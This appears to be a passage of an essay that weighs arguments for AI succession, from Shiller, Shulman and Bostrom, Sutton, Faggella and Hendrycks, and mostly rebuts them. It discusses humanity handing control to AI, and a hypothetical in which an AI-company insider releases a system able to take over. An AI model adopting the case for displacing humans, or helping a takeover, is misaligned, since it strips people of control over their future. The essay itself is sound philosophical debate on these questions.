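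The forecast starts to matter if waiting makes the fallback worse. Suppose the two futures are equally valuable, so H and A are both 1, and succession now has a 50 per cent chance of going well. If the fallback has only a 20 per cent chance of going well, waiting is worth 1 − 0.8p, where p is the chance of permanent collapse. This is less than the 0.5 that succession now is worth only if p is above 62.5 per cent.

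| Chance that the fallback goes well | Chance of permanent collapse above which succession now is better |
|---|---|
| 50% or more | Never |
| 40% | 83% |
| 20% | 62.5% |
| 0% | 50% |

Even if the fallback had no chance of going well, permanent collapse would have to be more likely than not for succession to be the better choice. That threshold is lower for a successionist who is more confident about AI. If succession now had a 95 per cent chance of going well and the fallback had none, a 5 per cent chance of permanent collapse would make the two choices equal. But Toby Ord's estimates of existential risk from climate change and other environmental damage add up to only about 0.2 per cent over the next century. With a risk that low, succession would need more than a 99.8 per cent chance of going well.

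In the model, reducing the risk of permanent collapse or improving the fallback could also make waiting better than succession now. If the chance of permanent collapse is 70 per cent and the fallback has a 20 per cent chance of success, waiting is worth 0.44 and succession now is worth 0.5. If conservation or better technology cut the chance of permanent collapse to 60 per cent, waiting would be worth 0.52. If the fallback's chance rose to 30 per cent instead, waiting would be worth 0.51.

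The model is crude in ways that could bias it for or against succession. It counts a failed succession as worth nothing, although some failures might leave people able to take back control and others could cause great suffering. It also counts a collapse that people recover from as no loss, although billions could die in it. But succession alone wouldn't save those people. They would need AI systems to feed and protect them, and people could build such systems while staying in control.

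### Is the chance to build AI closing?

A successionist can reply that waiting does threaten succession as a fallback, because people may lose the chance for good once industry weakens. Chip factories depend on so many suppliers that they might be among the first to fail in a collapse. Data on an unpowered solid-state drive can also fade within a few years, so survivors probably couldn't switch an old AI system back on.

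A likely collapse would be a reason for succession only if the collapse were permanent. If people rebuilt their industry, they could build AI again. Matt Putz suggests they might even find it easier to do safely, because they would know early on that a previous civilisation had reached something like human-level AI, so they could prepare.

If the collapse were permanent, people would have to build an AI fallback beforehand, but they wouldn't have to put it in charge as soon as they built it. A family that fears a flood can buy a boat while the shops are open without moving out of the house that day.

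The successionist's best answer is that a fallback able to survive the end of human industry would have to be running mines, power stations and factories before the collapse, and people might find it hard to keep control of such machines. This is a serious difficulty, because a fallback could turn into a handover that nobody chose. But it would be a strange reason to choose a handover deliberately, and it could equally be a reason to spend more on conservation and simpler fallbacks.

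Even someone who cares only about the AI future may do better by waiting. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) describes a 2021 model by Binder that compares the danger of launching superintelligence with the other dangers people face in the meantime. In this model, waiting is worthwhile as long as safety research improves the odds of a good outcome proportionally faster than those other dangers reduce them.

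Suppose the chance of permanent collapse is 0.1 per cent a year. Waiting 14 years would then reduce the future's expected value by about 1.4 per cent. If succession has a 50 per cent chance of going well today, research would need to raise that chance to only about 50.7 per cent to make up for the delay.

A delay of about that length is already under discussion. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported in July that the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, had proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040. Its researchers don't think people can prevent superintelligence, but think they can delay it by slowing research, making AI companies more open, and spreading power among more companies and countries. If governments don't agree to this, competition between companies and countries, rather than a shortage of resources, will force the pace.

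### Irreversibility and consent

Waiting also gives people a chance to learn something that might change their minds, which the simple model leaves out. Suppose an AI future is equally likely to be worth twice as much as a human one or, if the machines turn out to feel nothing, worth nothing, and that succession has an 80 per cent chance of going well. Choosing succession now is worth 0.8 on average, compared with 1 for a human future. If people wait until researchers know the answer, they can choose succession if it is worth 1.6 and otherwise keep the human future. Waiting is then worth 1.3 on average, and even a 20 per cent risk of losing everything in the meantime would reduce this only to 1.04. Researchers might never find the answer, but if they did, an irreversible choice made now would prevent people from using it.

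Bostrom makes the best-known recent case against waiting too long. He compares launching superintelligence to risky surgery for a patient who will otherwise die, and points out that about 170,000 people die every day. In his simplest model, people have 40 years left to live without superintelligence and 1,400 years with it, because it could cure diseases and ageing. If x is the chance that it kills everyone, launching it raises life expectancy when:

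(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This holds as long as x is below about 97 per cent. But Bostrom counts only the interests of people already alive, who would also gain the extra years. His argument can't support a succession that gives them no extra years. If they would live 40 more years either way, the condition becomes (1 − x) × 40 > 40, which is false however small the risk.

An average gain also doesn't amount to consent. A surgeon may not operate on everyone in a ward without their consent, even if most of them would probably benefit. The Swedish mathematician Olle Haggstrom, in *full speed ahead*, calls the case for speeding up AI abhorrent in present circumstances. He is 58, and writes that the race to superintelligence affects his own chances of living to 65. Even if Bostrom's calculation shows that the gamble has good odds, it doesn't establish that Haggstrom has agreed to take it.

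People who study humanity's long-term future may have unusual views about what would make it good. *Democratising Risk* argues that one influential approach in the field doesn't represent what most people want. It recommends democratic deliberation and studying catastrophes separately from the ethics of human extinction. Someone could then warn of a collapse without also deciding who should succeed humanity.

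A successionist might correctly answer that nobody has consented to the risk of collapse either, and that future generations can't consent to anything. Burning coal and emptying aquifers, for example, impose risks on people who had no say. But if the present generation keeps control and uses resources more carefully, its descendants can still decide to hand over to AI, whereas they couldn't take control back after an irrevocable handover.

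Even a reliable prediction can't settle whether succession is the right response. An 80-year-old woman will certainly die one day, but her heirs aren't entitled to her house while she is living in it. If AI succession will happen whatever people do, accepting it can't bring it about, and people should concentrate on making it less harmful. If accepting it would make it more likely, it isn't inevitable, and people need a reason to want it.

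## Which arguments for succession do not need a collapse?

Some arguments for AI succession don't depend on a forecast of collapse. The main one is based on the allocation premise, that finite resources would do more good if they went to artificial minds. Others start from the moral worth of future machines, the eventual death of the Earth, or the belief that nobody can stop AI from taking over.

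### Shiller's case for replacing humanity

The philosopher Derek Shiller, in *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (2017), gives the fullest defence of the allocation premise. The argument has five steps:

1. People will be able to create artificial minds that match natural ones in every way that matters morally, including consciousness, love and creativity. (Assumption)
2. They can fairly easily leave out human faults such as cruelty, bias and ageing. (Assumption)
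3. People should greatly improve the lives of future generations when this costs them comparatively little, even if it changes who those generations are. (The Future Beneficence Principle)
4. Effort, land, energy and raw materials are finite, and would support better lives if people spent them on artificial creatures. (The allocation premise)
5. So once such creatures are possible, people should "engineer the extinction of the human race" and give them the resources. (The Artificial Replacement Thesis)

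Shiller rules out force and suicide. Humanity would end because people had artificial successors instead of children, or because each generation was much smaller than the last. He thinks the last humans needn't be lonely, because they would have their artificial progeny for company. Since people may have a right to natural children, he leaves open whether replacing humanity is a duty and concludes only that it would be "the good and decent thing" to do.

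Shiller defends the Future Beneficence Principle by comparing it with a view most people accept, that the present generation shouldn't enrich itself slightly by leaving its descendants far worse off. The non-identity problem makes this view harder to justify than it looks. A large change in energy policy affects who meets whom and when they have children, so after a few generations different people exist. People born into a hotter world couldn't complain that the policy had made their lives worse, because without it they would never have been born. Shiller reasons that if the policy is still wrong, people must have a reason to prefer a future with better lives, whoever lives them, and so should accept a small sacrifice to bring that future about.

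A critic can accept the duty to protect the climate but reject Shiller's argument, because people may have stronger reasons to avoid ruining the future than to perfect it. Shiller replies that almost every large policy leaves some future people worse off, so a rule that counted harms and ignored benefits would forbid nearly all of them. But a rule could give benefits less weight than harms without ignoring them. If benefits counted half as much, a policy that did 100 units of good and 30 of harm would still be acceptable. An enormously better future could also outweigh the harm under such a rule, so the objection weakens Shiller's argument but doesn't defeat it.

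The requirement that the sacrifice be small is a bigger obstacle. Many people want grandchildren, and want their language, religion or life's work to continue among human beings. Shiller compares attachment to humanity with bias in favour of one's own sex or race. But losing what one cares about most is a sacrifice even if the attachment is unreasonable. If billions of people would have to make that sacrifice, the principle might not apply.

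Shiller answers three other objections:

- **Imperfection makes life better.** Designers could give artificial creatures whatever faults are good for them, he replies. Humans are unlikely to have ended up by luck with exactly the right amount of misery.
- **People could perfect themselves instead.** He thinks it would be easier to start afresh than to repair bodies that evolution didn't make easy to fix. Even perfect humans would still need food, space and farmland.
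- **Humans add to the world's diversity.** Designed minds could vary far more than people do, he replies, and society could keep a few small communities of humans for diversity's sake.

The last reply concedes a lot, since a species that survives in small communities isn't extinct. Shiller also suggests returning much of the Earth to nature, but in a footnote he finds it about equally plausible that people should eradicate all animal life and devote its resources to artificial creatures, which couldn't be done on the same land.

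### What the argument needs from scarcity

Shiller never says that anything will run out, so the record of failed forecasts doesn't affect his argument. A field that feeds people well might still do more good if it were covered with solar panels that powered artificial minds.

His argument does need resources to be limited. With unlimited land and energy, people could create as many happy artificial creatures as they wanted and still have children. Scarcity turns a reason to create artificial minds into a reason for humans to make way for them. Humans must also be using enough of what those minds need that the minds would have significantly more without humans.

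That difference shrinks quickly under Shiller's own gradual method. If women had one child each on average, every generation would be about half the size of the one before. After seven generations, or roughly 200 years, there would be about 65 million people instead of 8.3 billion. If each person used as much as people do now, this would free more than 99 per cent of the resources humanity uses today. Letting the last 65 million die out would free less than 1 per cent more. Even if the allocation premise is true, it therefore supports a smaller humanity much more strongly than extinction.

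### How digital minds could do more with less

Shiller says little about why artificial creatures would use resources more efficiently. Shulman and Bostrom (2020) explain much of this in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*. A digital mind runs on computer hardware and might have experiences that matter morally. Shulman and Bostrom describe nine ways a digital mind could become a "super-beneficiary", their term for a being that is superhumanly efficient at deriving well-being from resources.

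Some of these arguments are about quantity. Software is quick to copy, so the number of digital minds could grow until hardware or energy ran short. Each might also use fewer resources than a person, since it would not need food, housing or medicine. A mind that ran 1,000 times faster than a human brain could experience 1,000 years of life in one calendar year.

Other arguments are about how good each life could be. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that evolution made human pain stronger than human pleasure, because a few moments in a fire can end an animal's chance of having offspring, while no single meal improves that chance nearly as much. Designers could make minds whose pleasures were as intense as the worst human pain. They could also make minds that were easy to satisfy, such as one that wanted only for the universe to contain at least fourteen stars. On the simplest version of the theory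 that well-being means getting what one wants, this mind would have very high well-being. Most people would take that as a reason to doubt the theory rather than a reason to build the mind.

*Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that Shulman and Bostrom conflate two ways digital minds could outweigh people, through their numbers or through the strength of each one's claim. A million digital minds with lives as good as a human's have a million times as much well-being in total as one person, but none of them has a stronger claim than that person does. The difference matters on moral views that compare individuals' claims one at a time instead of adding them up.

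If efficiency is a reason to replace people with the successors Shiller describes, it is also a reason to replace those successors with more efficient minds. Shiller imagines creatures that fall in love and write novels about self-doubt, but Shulman and Bostrom think it would be a coincidence if minds of roughly human size produced the most welfare per unit of resources. If welfare grows more slowly than resource use as minds get larger, the best use of resources is a vast number of tiny minds, and if it grows faster, a few giant ones.

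### How much energy does a mind use?

Shulman and Bostrom give a hypothetical example in which the energy that sustains one person for a month could sustain ten digital minds for a year. The digital minds would get 120 times as much life from the same energy. The real figure depends on what counts as the person and the mind.

Humanity used about 17 terawatts in 2013, including transport, heating and industry. That is roughly 2,400 watts for each of 7.2 billion people. The table shows how many of each item that much power would run. The figures are approximate, and those for AI leave out cooling and the energy needed to make the chips.

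| What counts | Power | Number that 2,400 watts would run |
|---|---|---|
| A human brain | 20 watts | 120 |
| A human body on 2,400 kilocalories a day | 115 watts | 21 |
| An average person's total energy use | 2,400 watts | 1 |
| An average American's total energy use | 9,300 watts | A quarter |
| A server with eight Nvidia H100 AI chips, at full load | 10,200 watts | A quarter |
| One of 50 conversations running at once on that server | 200 watts | 12 |
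| A future AI system that uses as much power as a brain | 20 watts | 120 |

The figure of 50 conversations is only an illustration, but the last row describes a real engineering goal. *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (in which a system learns by trial and reward), has started a company to build an AI that learns in real time on about 20 watts. The company, Oak Lab, aims to run a mind with a trillion parameters (adjustable settings) on that power, according to Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*.

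If the whole server is one mind, it uses as much energy as four average people, so humans are more energy-efficient. If each conversation is a separate mind, the AI is twelve times as efficient as a person. If Oak Lab succeeds, the ratio is 120, as in Shulman and Bostrom's example. But that compares the energy used by a person's entire way of life with the energy a machine uses only for thinking. A 20-watt machine would only match a human brain's power use, and it would still need factories, power lines and repairs.

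Watts also don't measure welfare. The average American uses nearly four times as much energy as the average person worldwide, but isn't four times as happy. An elephant's body burns more than ten times as much energy as a human body, but nobody infers from this how much better or worse its life is. To infer a machine's welfare from its energy use, we would have to know whether it feels anything, how many separate minds it contains, and whether their experiences are good or bad, since an efficient machine that suffered would produce more suffering per watt.

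### Does more welfare justify replacing people?

Nobody yet knows whether an AI system can be conscious. Shiller assumes that people can build conscious machines, though he calls it "a very reasonable stance" to think that nobody could ever tell whether they had. He argues that if a machine behaves as people do because of similar internal processes, it probably has similar experiences. People reason the same way about other animals. This argument gives weak support for consciousness in today's language models, because they learned from human writing about feelings and would probably produce similar writing whether or not they felt anything.

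Doubt about consciousness doesn't defeat the argument by itself. Suppose the energy one person uses could run 120 AI systems, and there is a 10 per cent chance that they have experiences. If those experiences would make each system's life worth half as much as a human one, the expected value is 120 × 0.1 × 0.5, or six human lives, so someone who only maximises expected value would choose the machines. But there would be a 90 per cent chance of replacing people with machines that felt nothing, and people could not undo the mistake. As in the decision model for collapse, that is a strong reason to wait for better evidence.

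Consciousness might not be the only thing that gives a being moral status. In an interview with Qureshi and Wiblin, the philosopher Andreas Mogensen considers whether a being could matter because it is autonomous, even if nothing could make its life better or worse. If that were true of AI systems, people might owe them respect, but giving them more energy wouldn't benefit them. The allocation premise therefore requires AI systems to have moral status and be able to benefit from resources.

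Another objection is that existing people have a stronger claim than minds that don't exist yet. Shulman and Bostrom quote the philosopher Jan Narveson's slogan that morality is about "making people happy, not making happy people". If this is right, nobody has a duty to create blissful machines, and creating them would be wrong if it harmed existing people. Shulman and Bostrom reply that, on a strict version of this view, people would also have no moral reason to limit climate change for future generations. They think a weaker version, which gives existing people extra weight, may have wider appeal.

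Even a strict version would not protect people once digital minds exist, because those minds would have claims of their own. The philosopher Nicholas Agar has used this point to argue against creating beings with greater moral status than humans. If such beings' claims would oblige people to give up what they have, people have a reason not to create them. Someone can therefore accept that super-beneficiaries would be entitled to most of the world's resources and still conclude that nobody should build one.

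Shiller's argument also treats people as replaceable. Parents wouldn't exchange their daughter for a happier child, because they love her and not just her happiness. Shiller can answer that he would replace only future people, whom nobody yet loves. But humanity is also a continuing community, with languages, families and unfinished projects. The philosopher G. A. Cohen argued that people have reason to keep a valuable thing that already exists even when they could replace it with something somewhat better. Shiller says it is hard to see what of value in humans couldn't be replaced, but on Cohen's view we would have reason to keep humanity even if it could all be replaced, just as we have reason to keep an old friend rather than accept a perfect substitute. Cohen didn't think this reason was absolute, so a vastly better artificial future might outweigh it.

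### Is there room for both?

Shulman and Bostrom compare three policies: giving all resources to humans, giving all to digital super-beneficiaries, and giving 99.99 per cent to super-beneficiaries and 0.01 per cent to humans. They do not recommend replacing humanity. For someone who wants to maximise total well-being, the third policy is about 99.99 per cent as good as giving super-beneficiaries everything. Shulman and Bostrom think it could be at least 90 per cent as good for ordinary humans as keeping everything, because digital minds would make the world so much richer.

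Humanity could live on 0.01 per cent of the available energy only after enormous growth. If humans had received that share of the world's energy in 2013, each would have had about a quarter of a watt, far too little to keep a body alive. Even 0.01 per cent of the sunlight that reaches the Earth's surface would be only about half of what humanity used that year, and crops alone need far more sunlight than that. But the Sun emits about 3.8 × 10^26 watts in all directions, and 0.01 per cent of that would be over two billion times what humanity used in 2013.

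If machines captured much of the Sun's output, even a tiny share could make people very rich, but the same split on Earth alone would be a catastrophe. Until machines can use resources in space, a fair division would have to leave people a much larger share. Once they can, people who care little about how others use distant galaxies could agree to give most of them away. Alignment Forum's *Super-beneficiaries* suggests that many duty-based moral views may give little weight to how those galaxies are used, because such views are usually insensitive to scale.

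Growth alone wouldn't prevent conflict, because digital minds could multiply faster than resources. If their number doubled every year, it would outgrow a 10,000-fold increase in resources in a little over 13 years. They could also outvote humans in a democracy, or exhaust the funds for a basic income paid equally to every mind. Sharing the world with them would therefore require limits on copying. Shulman and Bostrom point out that people would probably accept similar limits on their own reproduction if they could make a baby every few minutes from garden waste.

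The agreement would also have to last after humans became the weaker side. Shulman and Bostrom suggest creating a large majority of contented digital minds that want to uphold human rights and property, though they worry that designing minds to consent may itself be wrong. In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (2023), they again consider a future in which humans share the world with digital minds, and warn against simply applying current human norms to it. They have no proven way to enforce such an agreement, but that is also a reason to be wary of creating a far more powerful population.

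### A worthier being

Dan Faggella's argument is about moral worth, not efficiency. Tech Policy Press' *Digital Eugenics and the Extinction of Humanity* quotes him calling the creation of a worthy successor the "great (and ultimately, only) moral aim" of artificial general intelligence. In *AI is not your tool or slave. It is your successor*, Shapiro (2026) understands Faggella's term "potentia" as something like the spark of life. Shapiro takes Faggella to argue that people have a moral duty to create a superior species and then step aside, a view Shapiro used to share but now rejects.

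Suppose a worthy successor were possible and worth as much as 10 billion human lives. A world with the successor and 8 billion people would still be worth more than a world with the successor alone. The successor's greater worth is a reason to create it and treat it well, but it gives people no reason to disappear unless they are using something the successor needs. In that case, the argument relies on the allocation premise.

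Faggella has also written of a being "above man as man is above rodents". Most people think a person matters more than a mouse, but few conclude that mice should die out to make room for more people. The comparison gives us more reason to worry about how a superior being might treat humans than to think that treatment would be right.

### The death of the Earth

Nobody seriously disputes that the Sun will eventually make the Earth too hot for life. According to an essay on OUPblog, Oxford University Press's blog, this will happen soon after the Sun starts expanding, about a billion years from now. The essay's question is whether civilisation could outlast the Solar System in the form of AI. Machines could probably cross interstellar space more easily than people, since they need no air or food and can switch themselves off for the journey.

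This is a good reason to develop technology that can eventually leave the Earth, but a billion years is over 3,000 times as long as our species has existed. Taking 10,000 years to decide what should follow humanity would use up 0.001 per cent of the time left. It would also put about 0.0002 per cent of the reachable universe out of range, based on Toby Ord's estimate that the expansion of the universe removes about one part in five billion each year.

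Reaching other stars doesn't require succession either. People could send machines to explore or settle other planets while keeping control of Earth, and AI might eventually help people travel there too. Because AI still depends on humans, a hasty succession could lead to the loss of both.

### Is succession inevitable?

Sutton has said that "succession to AI is inevitable" and that people should not resist it. In a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he based this on four claims: that no government or organisation speaks for all of humanity, that researchers will work out how intelligence works, that they won't stop at the human level, and that the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power over time.

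The claim about power is the most doubtful. Intelligence helped humans to dominate other animals, but the cleverest people rarely rule their own countries, because power also depends on laws, armies and property. Sutton is right that nobody speaks for all of humanity, but governments still restricted the gases that were destroying the ozone layer. AI is far more profitable than those gases, so controlling it will be harder, which makes succession more likely but not certain.

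Many people who build AI seem to share Sutton's expectation without his enthusiasm. The AI builder who told Teslo that handover was the best outcome available said "we cannot stop" superintelligence at this point. Teslo thought the builder sounded resigned, as if someone else had already settled the matter. But AI companies help decide whether superintelligence arrives, so their staff can't treat it as a fact of nature like the ageing of the Sun.

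Sutton also makes a claim about value. When asked about human extinction, he said it would be OK if "we were holding the universe back" from being the best it could be. But humans could hold the universe back only by using resources that would do more good elsewhere or by preventing others from using them. Sharing the universe would answer this worry about resources. People could keep their own planet and let machines settle distant space.

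Google co-founder Larry Page told Elon Musk during an argument that many kinds of intelligence would one day compete for resources and "the best would win", according to an account quoted in *Making Sense of the Death Race*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. But winning such a contest shows only that the winner is good at getting resources. Rats have displaced many island birds, and few people think the islands are better for it. Robin Hanson's evolutionary case for welcoming AI descendants has the same weakness.

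### Hendrycks's attack on utilitarianism

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, thinks the greatest danger comes from compassion. In AI Frontiers' *Suicidal Compassion* (2026), he criticises total utilitarianism, the view that people should produce the largest possible sum of well-being, whoever has it. He argues that if AI systems could get more "pleasure per watt" than humans, a utilitarian would have to prefer them. Shulman and Bostrom agree that the simplest version of the theory implies this. Under that version, if super-beneficiaries (beings that get far more well-being from resources than humans do) already existed and everyone complied perfectly with the theory, people ought to transfer all resources to them and "let humanity perish if we are no longer instrumentally useful".

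Hendrycks is not reassured by the offer of 0.01 per cent, which he compares to a terrarium. He thinks utilitarians forced to choose between humans and AI systems would almost certainly choose the AI systems. The terrarium comparison understates how much humans would have, since a ten-thousandth of the Sun's output would be vast wealth. But it is fairer about power, because people in a terrarium depend on whoever owns it.

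He also describes how someone could face this choice in practice. Suppose voters decide to keep humans in control of all parts of society. A utilitarian at an AI company who thought this would deprive future AI systems of an enormous amount of well-being might be tempted to release a system that could take over. This could happen even if nobody involved wanted human extinction, as long as they considered the risk worth taking.

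It is uncertain how many people think this way. Hendrycks cites Andrew Critch, who estimates from his own impressions that about 10 per cent of AI professionals are comfortable with human extinction because they think AI will be morally superior, and another 5 per cent because they think it will be fitter to survive. Hendrycks also lists friendships and marriages that link Anthropic's leaders to the effective altruism movement, but these ties don't show what any of the leaders would do in such a dilemma. He concedes that perhaps none of them would endorse extinction.

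Participants in the Effective Altruism Forum discussion *Utilitarianism / Extinction / EA's* disagree about the essay. The person who started the discussion calls the essay well-informed and says effective altruists need an answer to it. One critic replies that a utilitarian can want humans to stay in control, because AI systems might feel nothing, might suffer, or might not create a flourishing future. The critic also complains that Hendrycks treats an unwelcome conclusion as proof that impartial utilitarianism is false. An appalling conclusion is usually evidence against a moral theory, but it isn't proof, since people were once appalled by the suggestion that slaves had equal rights.

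Hendrycks prefers a theory called Eigenism, in which each person's concern for others depends on how closely connected they are. It explains why parents may put their own child first, but it might not protect humanity as he hopes. Shulman and Bostrom point out that people may be more closely tied to the AI systems that work with and advise them than to human strangers on the other side of the world. If connection determines what we owe others, someone who talks to an AI every day could owe more to it than to those strangers.

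### Why people come to believe it

Jan Kulveit, who also co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, argues in *The Memetics of AI Successionism* (2025) that these ideas spread because they meet people's needs. He says most people who build advanced AI know the arguments that it could be catastrophic, but also want to think of themselves as good. Successionism removes this conflict by letting them see themselves as heroes who are creating a better future. Kulveit thinks such ideas can therefore spread whether or not they are true.

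The first reply to his post, apparently by the AI researcher Richard Ngo, objects that it is bad form to psychologise one's opponents before answering their arguments. He adds that someone could write much the same post about people who worry about AI safety. The objection is correct in that explaining why people hold a belief doesn't show that the belief is false. Shiller likewise explains resistance to replacement as attachment to our own species, and this doesn't refute his critics either.

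Kulveit's account still gives people a reason to check a belief more carefully when it flatters them or justifies their salary. He acknowledges that the body of his post doesn't test whether successionist claims are true, and he adds some direct arguments in an appendix. One is that successionists often defend the modest claim that some form of succession might be desirable one day, then treat it as support for the much bolder claim that the forms likely to happen if nobody prevents them are good.

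Shiller's argument supports only the modest claim. He assumes that people can choose the character of their successors and ensure that the successors' lives go well, and he rules out replacing people against their will. None of these conditions would hold if an AI took control because companies were racing to build it and nobody knew how to stop.
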